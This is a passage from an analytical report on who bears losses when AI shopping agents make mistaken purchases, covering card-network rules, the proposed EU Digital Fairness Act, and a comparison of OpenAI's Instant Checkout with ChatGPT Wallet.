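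Buyers' rights are doubtful when the agent itself makes an error. Goodwin thinks the important dispute in these cases is between the buyer and the company that provides the agent, and neither regulation settles it. The agent can't be held legally responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, so the buyer would have to bring a claim against the provider, perhaps for breach of contract or a defective product. Participants in the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would do this. Legal fees could easily exceed $200, and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from joining a class action, so even a buyer with a good case may get nothing.

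Advice to consumers has tended to blur these distinctions. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, as saying that banks treat whatever an authorized AI does as the customer's responsibility. Banks are likely to respond that way to an agent's mistake. But the article also suggests that a hacked account could leave people paying for orders they never authorized, which is too pessimistic. A hacker's order is still unauthorized, although a buyer may struggle to convince a bank of this if the order came from the usual account and agent.

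NerdWallet calls the legal protections "murky" in guidance that Bramwell (2026) republished for accountants in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. For agents' errors, that is a better description than Kiplinger's conclusion that "there isn't much you can do".

Kiplinger's advice to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing and revoke the agent's access fits the regulations well. Contacting the bank matters more than the article suggests, because under both regulations a buyer's liability for someone who exceeds their permission continues until the bank or issuer learns that the permission has ended. Switching the agent off in an app's settings may not end that liability.

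Kiplinger also recommends giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This limits how much the agent can lose, but debit payments give the buyer weaker rights over wrong or defective goods. A credit card is therefore better for a single expensive purchase, while a small account may be better for someone worried about a series of bad purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that agents looking for lower costs may send payments through new systems outside the card networks, such as cryptocurrency systems. An agent that chooses how to pay could therefore reduce its user's rights without the user knowing.

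Card companies' rules can give buyers more protection or less. In April, American Express announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents, Fortune (2026) reported. It is the only credit card provider to offer this, according to Kiplinger. Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions, according to Chargeflow.

### Whether this could have sunk Instant Checkout

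Instant Checkout required shoppers to confirm each purchase. If ChatGPT had chosen a speaker instead of headphones, or a $200 pair instead of a $100 pair, the shopper would have seen the item and the total before approving the order. A shopper who approved it could hardly have argued that the payment was unauthorized. Shoppers might still have carelessly approved a mistake, as they do on ordinary websites.

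A shopper could have confirmed an order because of a false description from ChatGPT. If it wrongly called some headphones waterproof and the store's listing made no such claim, the store would have delivered what it agreed to sell, and the shopper would have had a weak claim against the card issuer. This risk is smaller now that shoppers pay on the store's own website, but it remains.

The experts who worry about dispute rights are mostly concerned with purchases unlike those made through Instant Checkout. Goodwin writes about payments that nobody reviews individually, and Chargebacks911 writes about purchases made without confirmation at the moment of sale. The Consumer Bankers Association defines agentic payments narrowly enough to exclude Instant Checkout, because shoppers took part when they authorized the payment.

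Shoppers may not have known any of this, and some might have avoided the "Buy" button because they feared an AI's mistakes, even though they would have had the chance to catch them. Merchants also had reason to worry because, as merchants of record, they bore the cost of chargebacks. Either fear could have slightly reduced sales or participation. But the dispute gap is a poor explanation for the withdrawal, because OpenAI, Walmart and Etsy did not mention disputes when they explained what had gone wrong, and a feature with so few orders can't have produced many disputes.

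It matters much more for delegated purchases, including the routine ones that Walmart's Daniel Danker thought customers would gladly hand over. The risk is tolerable for laundry detergent, since the wrong bottle costs a few dollars and will probably get used anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a person telling an agent to book a weekend in Miami for under $700. That person would be wise to check the flights before the agent pays under the present rules.

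## Who bears the loss from an agent's mistake: card rules and proposed laws

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a consumer who tells an agent to buy a replacement filter. The agent buys the wrong filter at double the price. If the right one costs $40, the buyer has spent $80 and still needs a filter. Unless the store takes the wrong one back, the buyer, the merchant, the card issuer or the company that provides the agent must bear the loss. Card companies have begun to set differing rules for who bears it, but lawmakers mostly have not yet decided.

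### Who could have prevented the mistake

One common principle is to assign a loss to whoever could have prevented it at the least expense, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. Which party that is depends on what went wrong. The buyer may have given the wrong model number, the store may have listed the filter as fitting machines it doesn't fit, or the agent may have matched the instruction to the listing badly even though both were correct.

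If buyers bear the loss from an agent's mistake, they will write clearer instructions, set lower limits and check orders more often. They will also delegate less, since the point of delegating a purchase is not having to check it. FBT Gibbons objects that these buyers lack the dispute rights they rely on for every other electronic payment. That overstates the difference, because someone who picks the wrong filter on a website can't make the bank reverse the payment either, though that person at least saw the page before paying.

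Buyers also can't improve the software. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases and gets 100 of them wrong, at a loss of $200 each, and its provider could prevent half of these errors by spending $3,000. If buyers bear the losses, they lose $20,000 and the provider saves $3,000 by doing nothing, unless enough of them notice and leave. A provider that had to cover the losses would spend the $3,000 to avoid $10,000 of them. Even if it passed on both the $3,000 and the remaining $10,000 in losses, buyers would pay an extra $1.30 per purchase instead of losing $2 on average.

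The AI provider is usually in the best position to prevent mistakes, because it has both the instruction and the listing, can test the agent on thousands of orders, and can make the agent ask a question when the match is doubtful. A New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney spoke at the annual conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for US banks.

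Making providers pay also has drawbacks. Some buyers who regretted a purchase would claim the agent had made a mistake, and others would be less careful about the model number. Providers would probably ask for confirmation more often, refuse expensive orders or charge more. Small companies might not be able to bear the risk, which would leave the business to companies the size of OpenAI and Google.

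A merchant can correct its listings, and it can often undo a mistake more cheaply than anyone else because it can resell an unopened filter. But a merchant that receives a valid order can't know that the buyer wanted a different filter. If merchants had to pay for errors they couldn't see, many would have good reason to block agents.

Card issuers have a similar problem. PYMNTS noted that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The bank can block an $80 payment if it knows the limit was $50, but it can't tell from an $80 charge at a hardware store whether the agent bought the right model. An issuer that had to pay for agents' mistakes would probably decline more of their purchases, including correct ones.

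Issuers' identity checks already wrongly flag agents, as merchants' fraud checks do. FBT Gibbons explains that with 3-D Secure, the standard check for online card payments, an agent's unusual signals lead the issuer's system to ask for a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the message, so the payment fails.

Strict rules for card issuers could also push purchases outside the card system. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. These payments settle instantly and give the buyer no right to a chargeback.

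An issuer can at least spread losses over many customers, and may be able to recover them from the provider. FBT Gibbons recommends that banks settle this in their contracts, including which records each party must keep. It also warns banks not to assume that an AI company has tested its models as thoroughly as a bank would have to. If a rule made the issuer refund the buyer, the provider could therefore still bear the final loss, and the buyer wouldn't have to sue anyone.

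### Visa holds the cardholder responsible

Visa had added explicit rules on agents' purchases to its public rulebook by April 2026. According to Chargeflow's description of the 24 October edition, section 4.1.23 sets out the duties of agent platforms. Before an agent stores a card or acts on a payment instruction, the cardholder must give consent and pass an identity check. The instruction must have an expiry date. The agent may use only criteria the cardholder has set, and it must pay with the token created for it and send the cardholder's details to the merchant. A confirmation of the order must remain available for at least 120 days. Cardholders can also consent to repeated purchases, which continue until the cardholder changes or cancels them or the consent expires.

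The same section makes the cardholder responsible for any action the agent's provider takes, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*).

Under these provisions, the provider has most of the duties but the buyer bears most of the cost. If a buyer sets a $50 limit and the agent spends $80, the provider has apparently broken Visa's rule on following the cardholder's criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa may disqualify the provider, which is a serious threat to a company whose agents keep making errors, but disqualification doesn't refund the buyer.

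Visa's approach has a practical advantage. Merchants can't see what a buyer told an agent, so they will accept agents' orders more readily if the buyer can't easily disown them. Chargeflow advises merchants to cite the clause when a cardholder says the agent acted alone.

Visa has added no procedure for disputes over agents' purchases, so FBT Gibbons goes too far in concluding that Visa now has an express rule for deciding these cases. According to TinyFish, Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have no reason code for agents and no field where a bank could enter the buyer's instructions. A cardholder who denies making a purchase uses the same dispute category as before. Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* describes the division of losses among merchants, issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. Even Visa's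 *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026), a paper from its consulting business, lists liability among the things that still have to evolve.

The clause also can't remove rights that federal law gives buyers. Regulations E and Z would still protect a buyer whose card someone used without authority, even if that person was a thief who had taken over the agent provider's systems, whose payment "any actions" would include if read literally. Visa's clause matters most for ordinary mistakes, where those regulations offer buyers little or uncertain protection.

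### American Express covers registered agents' errors

American Express made the opposite choice in April, when it promised to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by registered agents. A buyer who is responsible for the wrong filter under Visa's rule should therefore get the money back if they used an American Express card and the agent is registered.

American Express could make this promise more easily than Visa. It issues many of its own cards as well as running the network, so it can set the rule and pay for it. Visa doesn't issue cards, so a similar promise would commit the banks that issue them to paying.

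The registration condition limits what American Express has to pay for, and could also reduce errors. The company could refuse to register agents that make too many mistakes, or require their providers to repay it. Either would put pressure on the companies that can fix the software. Without that pressure, American Express would be paying for errors it can't prevent, and would have reason to keep the list of registered agents short. The ordinary rules would apply to buyers who used unregistered agents.

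The promise also depends on what counts as erroneous. Buying the wrong filter at double the price clearly should count, but a buyer who only regrets a purchase has no error to report. Cases such as Goodwin's airline ticket with the one-hour connection fall in between.

### What a record of the buyer's instructions can settle

Mastercard has mostly worked on ways to prove what the buyer wanted. In March 2026 it announced Verifiable Intent, an open specification it developed with Google. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, and Chargeflow says the principles Mastercard has published for agent payments don't cover liability.

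Verifiable Intent links the buyer's identity, the buyer's request and the agent's actions in one tamper-resistant record. For the filter, the record might contain the buyer's request for a certain model at no more than $50, followed by the agent's order for a different model at $80. If someone later changed the limit to $100, others could detect the change. The system also allows selective disclosure, so each party receives only the details it needs. For example, a store could confirm that the buyer had approved an order without learning the highest price the buyer would have paid.

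Like the signed records in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, this record could prove that the agent had broken its instructions, but it would not determine who owes the $80. Under Visa's rule, the cardholder is responsible. American Express would cover the loss if the agent were registered, and the New York attorney's proposal would make the provider pay.

TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* uses the airline ticket to argue that an agent can stay within its limits and still make a bad purchase. A perfect record would hurt the traveler, because it would prove that the agent had followed its instructions. If providers had to pay only when an agent exceeded its instructions, they could avoid liability by having agents follow them very literally.

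Good records would still make some rules more workable. A rule that made providers pay for errors would be less risky for them if they could show that a buyer had asked for exactly what arrived. Software can also check a purchase against the buyer's recorded instructions before the payment goes through. FBT Gibbons describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as rejecting purchases that exceed the consumer's limits. Like a capped payment token, the protocol would probably not stop the purchase of a $40 filter that is within the limit but doesn't fit.

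### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Much of it deals with matters such as manipulative design and influencer marketing. Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers, and would apply to a retailer's own shopping assistant as well as to an independent agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that the consumer would have to choose one of three settings on first use:

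1. The consumer confirms every contract the agent proposes.
2. The consumer confirms only certain contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price.
3. The agent makes contracts without confirmation.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show basic information, including the price and the merchant's identity, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Dolejš also cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks the definition could cover simple tools that follow fixed rules and would apply even if the user approves every purchase. It would therefore probably have covered a service like Instant Checkout if OpenAI had offered it in Europe.

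A buyer who asked to confirm anything above €50 would have a chance to stop a wrong filter at €80 but not one at €40. Article 26 would let buyers decide how much of this risk to take, but they would have to decide on first use, before they knew how often the agent made mistakes. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticizes the Act as a whole for leaving too much responsibility with users. Her objection fits Article 26 fairly well, although being able to change the setting later reduces the problem.

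The proposal is stricter about conflicts of interest. If the provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has turned confirmation off. Legal 500 notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask before each purchase that involves a conflict.

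This would have applied to the 4% fee that OpenAI charged Shopify's merchants. Shoppers in Instant Checkout already confirmed their orders, so the main new duty would have been to disclose the fee at that point. But if OpenAI had added delegated purchases and kept the fee, the agent would have had to ask the shopper before every sale that earned it, which would have defeated much of the purpose of delegating.

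The law professor Christoph Busch, whose research the Commission used, says the disclosure duty should keep agents from becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš. A group of global banks raised a similar concern in September, when it warned of safety risks in agentic commerce and published a set of principles, PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports. Banks may have to handle complaints if agents serve someone else's interests, but they also compete with AI companies for customers' attention, so they aren't neutral about whom shoppers trust.

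Article 26 does not appear to settle who pays for an honest mistake. It leaves the validity of contracts to national law and excludes financial services. The proposal's introductory text says that people keep their consumer rights when they use an agent. EU law already lets them return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That would cover the loss on the filter, apart from any return postage, but not the loss on the airline ticket.

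Under the proposal, a provider that skipped a required confirmation could be fined. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. This gives providers a strong reason to build the confirmation steps but less reason to make the agent choose the right filter. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

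### Whether to write new rules now

On 14 July 2026, the UK Treasury opened a consultation on payment services that asked directly whether the rules on consent, security checks and who bears losses should change for agents. It closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published its response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow. Under current UK law, payment providers usually bear the loss from unauthorized payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The hard question is therefore whether the buyer's consent covers an agent's mistaken purchase.

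DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the British competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, sets out how existing rules already apply to personal AI agents.

American officials have said less about what should change. In a September speech, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to shopping with agents and listed liability, fraud and sign-in checks among the open problems. Later that month, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, and said that audit trails show what really happened. Chargeflow reports both men's remarks, neither of which created a new rule.

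Ferguson is right that an audit trail can show what happened, and his agency can act against a company that deceives people about its agent. But an agent can buy the wrong filter without its provider deceiving anyone. With either an audit trail or Verifiable Intent, the buyer then has good evidence but no clear right to a refund.

Lawmakers could reasonably wait before setting rules. Agents have made few purchases so far. Visa reported in December 2025 that its partners had completed hundreds of real agent purchases in controlled pilots, which is too few to show which mistakes will be common. Card companies are also trying different rules. If shoppers prefer American Express because it covers agents' errors, Visa and its banks will have a reason to match it. If that coverage proves too expensive, lawmakers will have avoided imposing it on everyone. A law written now might also require confirmations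 that better agents would make unnecessary.

In a paper summarized in MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025), Busch argued for acting earlier because, without specific rules, consumers would be exposed and companies that build agents would lack legal certainty. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

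An amendment that only preserved Regulation E's existing rights wouldn't get the filter buyer a refund, because the regulation has never treated a poor choice of goods as an error. The Bureau would have to add agents' mistakes to the list of errors, or change its comment on people who exceed their instructions. It would also have to decide who approves agents. If banks did, they could use the power to keep out competitors, and if the standard were too loose, banks would have to pay for the mistakes of badly made software.

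Few buyers will sue over such small sums, so courts will have few chances to fill the gap. The closest recent decision doesn't obviously help buyers either. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon's site. On the facts before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal anti-hacking law, as Legal 500 explains. Payment law uses different tests, but a bank could cite the ruling to argue that the agent was only the buyer's tool.

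If lawmakers wait, card companies and AI providers will write the terms, and buyers will have little chance to negotiate them. This matters less while buyers approve each payment, as they do at the launch of ChatGPT Wallet. For delegated purchases, lawmakers could start with a narrow rule that makes the provider pay when its agent breaks a recorded limit on price, merchant or date. Providers could avoid most of that cost by having software check the limits before each payment. Waiting makes more sense for mistakes like the one-hour connection, because nobody yet knows how often agents will make them or how well buyers could have warned against them.

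## ChatGPT Wallet as a test of the three explanations

OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026, so the three explanations can be checked against what happened after the withdrawal. If shoppers did not want to buy in ChatGPT, OpenAI had little reason to invest further in payments. If unready systems were the problem, one would expect OpenAI to return once merchants could rely on a shared system instead of connecting to ChatGPT one at a time. If merchants wanted to make the sale themselves, one would expect any new payment feature to leave checkout with them.

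These expectations were reconstructed after the event, when it is easy to make an explanation fit. At least two people did make forecasts beforehand. Chris Jones wrote in March that the hardest infrastructure work would take years, and Eric Seufert predicted in October 2025 that retailers would admit outside agents only through narrow partnerships on terms that favored the retailers.

OpenAI might also have returned to payments regardless of what had gone wrong, because it has money to spend and competitors to keep up with. Suppose someone in March thought demand and infrastructure were equally likely to be the main cause, and put the chance of a new payment feature within a year at 50% if the cause was demand and 80% if it was infrastructure. After the launch, they should put the probability of infrastructure at about 62% and of demand at about 38%. This shift is modest, so the design of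 the new feature is better evidence of the cause than the fact that OpenAI built one.

### The Visa partnership

On 10 June 2026, about three months after the withdrawal, OpenAI and Visa announced a partnership to let AI agents make payments. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's agents would browse, compare products and buy them, while Visa authorized the payments and monitored them for fraud. Visa would supply payment tokens tied to a particular agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that the agent could, in principle, shop at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa.

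The companies described a plan without a launch date, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that they did not yet know exactly what users would see. Visa's Rubail Birwadker thought the product could feel like Apple Pay or Shop Pay. Users would set spending caps, choose permitted merchants and decide which purchases needed their approval, so that agents could eventually buy without a manual checkout each time. OpenAI's coding agents might also buy computing power for themselves within these limits.

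The deal makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had lost interest in payments. OpenAI was already preparing new storage for card details in February, and the Visa agreement probably took some time to negotiate. The company seems to have given up one payment design but kept working on others.

Birwadker also told Axios that what people learn from chatbots influences more than one in five transactions. Even if that is right, it is evidence that people use chatbots for research, which is already part of the demand explanation.

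### Shopify opens its checkouts

*Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that on 28 September Shopify began letting browser agents, which operate websites inside a shopper's own browser, check out at all its eligible merchants. These agents could already search a Shopify store and fill a cart. They can now also enter discount codes, adjust the delivery details and complete the purchase with the shopper's approval (McSaveney, 2026, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*).

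Merchants didn't have to set anything up, and McSaveney found no documented way for them to turn it off. By contrast, at most about 30 Shopify merchants were known to be selling through Instant Checkout before OpenAI withdrew it. This supports the view that onboarding merchants one by one was a serious and avoidable obstacle. It also suggests that many Shopify stores already had checkouts an agent could use, although nobody has reported how often agents' orders fail there.

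Shopify's sales figures are good evidence that AI recommendations lead to sales, but not that people want an agent to pay. In the first quarter of 2026, orders linked to AI searches were nearly 13 times their level a year earlier and visits from AI services were eight times as high, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify AI Search Orders Reach Nearly 13 Times Year-Earlier Level*. If the two figures cover the same shoppers, orders per visit rose by about 60%. But the quarter ended six months before Shopify opened its checkouts to agents, and very few of its merchants had Instant Checkout, so nearly all these shoppers must have found a product with AI and then paid for it themselves.

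### Retailers choose different policies

Larger retailers differ in how much they let outside agents do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's assistant Sparky takes over the basket.

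Amazon blocks outside agents while building its own. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that Amazon moved against Meta's shopping assistant Muse almost immediately. Amazon's policy has a large effect because 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on its website, PYMNTS reported. If that share holds, an agent that can't buy from Amazon misses about six in ten AI-assisted purchases, however well its payment system works.

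United Airlines announced a similar restriction two days before OpenAI launched its wallet. Steele reports that United's policy also covers agents that reach the airline through travel agencies and other booking sites.

### How a Wallet purchase works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, it was available only to adults in the United States who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro and had an eligible US card. They use it through dots, the personal AI agents that OpenAI introduced in late September.

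Suppose a subscriber wants running shoes for less than $100. They add a card to the Wallet once and ask a dot to find the shoes. When the dot has an order ready, they look over the items, the total and the card. To approve it, they scan their face or fingerprint or pass a similar security check. This creates a record of what the subscriber authorized, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

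The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The token works only for that transaction (Owen, 2026, *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*). The store charges the token, and the charge goes to the subscriber's real card. Neither the dot nor the store sees the real card details.

The token has the same parts as an ordinary card, so the store can accept it through its existing checkout. But OpenAI warns that the store's website must not accidentally block agents, and that its payment and fraud systems must recognize legitimate agent purchases. Otherwise the dot may not reach the checkout, or the store may decline or cancel a valid order.

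To help with this, OpenAI published a Commerce Partner Playbook for businesses. Constantin reports that it covers how to let ChatGPT's agents through firewalls, upload product feeds and set up business profiles in ChatGPT. OpenAI is also working with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment companies Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe.

### The two designs compared

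| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant integration | The merchant connected to ChatGPT through ACP | The merchant uses its existing checkout but must let agents through |
| Control of checkout | ChatGPT displayed the checkout and the merchant's server processed the order | The merchant runs its own checkout and the agent uses it |
| Buyer confirmation | The buyer confirmed the order in the chat | The buyer reviews the order and passes a security check |
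| Payment token | Limited to one merchant and a maximum amount | Limited to one transaction and issued by the card network |
| Dispute protection | The card's usual protections; the merchant handled refunds and chargebacks | The card's usual protections; the merchant still controls returns |
| OpenAI's fee | 4% for Shopify's merchants | None for now |
| Availability | ChatGPT users in the United States, at few merchants | Some paying US subscribers, potentially at many merchants |

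The Wallet launched with potentially far more stores within reach than the few that offered Instant Checkout, but its audience was small compared with Instant Checkout's large potential audience. By the end of the third quarter, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying users. Even if every paying user had the Wallet, it would reach only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and Pro subscribers are only some of those paying users.

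The two designs are most alike in how they handle refunds and disputes. Instant Checkout left refunds and chargebacks to the merchant, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*. Wallet users also deal directly with the store, and they keep their card's protections for eligible disputes with businesses, such as one over a defective item.

These protections may not help if the dot orders the shoes in the wrong size and the subscriber approves the order without noticing. When the Visa partnership began, Visa's Jack Forestell said disputes would still depend on whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly (Fortune, 2026). The record of the fingerprint scan would help the store argue that the subscriber intended the purchase, so the check that protects subscribers against thieves also makes it harder for them to dispute an order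 they approved carelessly.

American Express promised in April to cover errors by registered agents, which might include buying the wrong shoes. But *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) mentions only the benefits and protections of the relevant card, subject to its terms, so subscribers can't be sure that the April promise covers a dot's mistakes.

### OpenAI's plan for delegated purchases

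At launch, the Wallet allowed only purchases that the user confirmed, which was narrower than the plan OpenAI announced with Visa in June. OpenAI still expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", as Steele quotes. Users would approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, product categories or time periods. OpenAI says it would add stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorized.

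For example, a subscriber might let a dot spend up to $40 a month on household supplies. If the laundry detergent was running low, the dot could order more without asking. The limits would stop a $300 order or a pair of shoes, but not a $15 bottle of the wrong detergent. Visa's rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions but has no separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases, so it is uncertain whether the subscriber could get the $15 back.

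Letting customers delegate routine purchases would test Daniel Danker's belief that they would gladly do so. Neither Instant Checkout nor the first version of the Wallet allowed this. Even if few people use the current Wallet, people might still use one that buys detergent on its own.

### Does the Wallet support the infrastructure explanation?

The Wallet removes much of the work of connecting merchants one by one. For payments, the card networks can serve as the kind of shared layer that Katyal recommended, because merchants already accept their cards. OpenAI returned with this design, as one would expect if the old connections had been a major obstacle.

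The timing fits Jones's forecast less well. He expected the hardest problems to take years, but OpenAI returned after about eight months. It seems to have avoided those problems rather than solved them. Jones worried about keeping exact sizes and stock levels current across many systems. A dot that visits the shoe store's own website can see what the store shows any other customer, so a stale product feed matters less when the dot places the order. An error on the store's own page will still cause a problem.

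This suggests a different version of the infrastructure explanation. Many merchants' systems may already have been good enough, and the missing technology may have been agents that could use ordinary websites, along with a safe way for those agents to pay. Aaron McPherson predicted that agents would soon use websites built for people, and the Wallet fits that prediction better than it fits Jones's call to work on the foundations first.

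Fraud checks remain a problem. Stores that have spent years learning to block bots now have to distinguish a customer's bot from a thief's. OpenAI's work with fraud-prevention companies indicates that it takes this problem seriously. But its warning about declined orders doesn't show how common they are, or that Instant Checkout lost many sales to similar failures.

### Does it support the control explanation?

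In March, Forrester advised merchants to hold on to the checkout process, its data and the profit margin it protects. The Wallet lets them keep much of this. OpenAI says sellers keep their customer relationships and control pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. Constantin reports that Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, told CNBC the goal was to focus on merchants and the card networks. This is roughly what one would expect if merchants' objections had helped end Instant Checkout.

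But a merchant can run the checkout without having the customer's attention. A customer who sends a dot may never see the page that suggests socks, and the store learns less about the customer's tastes from the dot's clicks than it would from the customer's own browsing.

Merchants also have less choice about taking part. They had to opt in to Instant Checkout, but a Wallet purchase can go through at an ordinary checkout unless the merchant blocks the agent. This is nearly the opposite of the narrow, explicit partnerships that Seufert predicted. Walmart's arrangement with Google, in which Sparky takes over the basket, fits his prediction much better.

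OpenAI could have chosen this design even if no merchant had cared about control, because using the stores' own checkouts is a quick way to reach many merchants. The design therefore supports both the infrastructure and control explanations and doesn't help decide between them.

Amazon's policy is better evidence that control matters to some retailers. Amazon has some of the most advanced systems in retail, so an unready checkout can't easily explain why it turns agents away and gives up at least some sales. But Amazon is also building competing agents, so its motives may differ from those of a retailer with no agent of its own. QVC, another large retailer, made the opposite choice and admits agents. Amazon's block also counts against Forrester's suggestion that OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout to hand checkout over to Amazon.

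The comparison is further complicated because the Wallet charges merchants no fee. Fortune reported in June that merchants had considered Instant Checkout's 4% fee too high. If merchants welcome the Wallet, it may be because they keep the checkout or because they pay no fee. It would be easier to tell which mattered if OpenAI later introduced a fee and changed nothing else.

### What would show demand?

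The Wallet shows that OpenAI thinks people may want to buy through its agents. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that Nayak called it "the next step" after product discovery, for people who have found something they are excited to buy. OpenAI gave much the same reason for Instant Checkout, which led to few sales.

OpenAI could also have launched the Wallet without strong evidence of demand. Meta's Muse reached the top of the App Store charts shortly before OpenAI introduced dots, so OpenAI may have wanted to keep up with Meta. The first release was small, and OpenAI takes no share of sales for now. Owen reasonably reads the launch as a way to build relationships with merchants and card networks, not to earn income immediately.

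No figures for Wallet users, orders or completed purchases have turned up. The 1.2 billion weekly users mentioned in launch coverage are users of ChatGPT, not the Wallet. Shopify's growth in AI orders came before the Wallet existed, so it doesn't measure Wallet use either.

On 4 December, three weeks after the launch and in time for holiday shopping, American Express and OpenAI began extending the Wallet to Plus subscribers with eligible Amex cards and access to dots, Apetrei reports. The expansion suggests the companies had found no problem serious enough to stop it, but it is weak evidence of strong sales because they may have been following their original schedule. Luke Gebb of American Express had told CNBC that the limited start was intentional and that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" when it wanted to, according to Owen.

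Future sales could still help test the demand explanation, because the Wallet is fairly similar to Instant Checkout for shoppers. In both, an AI system presents an order and the shopper approves it without visiting the store's website. If people buy readily through the Wallet, it will be harder to argue that they avoided Instant Checkout because they wanted to pay on the merchant's own site. If they don't, the cause could be either a dislike of buying this way or distrust of the agent. Steele points out that potential customers have read about AI systems making things up and about security breaches by OpenAI's own models.

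OpenAI could separate some of these causes by publishing figures for each step. Suppose that, of 1,000 subscribers with access to the Wallet, 400 add a card and ask their dots to prepare 500 orders. They approve 450, but only 300 go through because stores block the agent or decline the payment. Demand would look healthy among these subscribers, and the 150 lost orders would point to problems with infrastructure or control. To tell which, OpenAI would also have to separate accidental failures from deliberate blocks.

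In another case, only 20 of the 1,000 add a card, and nearly every order they approve goes through. The payment system would be working well, but few people would be using it. Even the higher figures might not apply to ChatGPT's other users, because Pro subscribers are probably more willing than most to let an AI agent do things for them.
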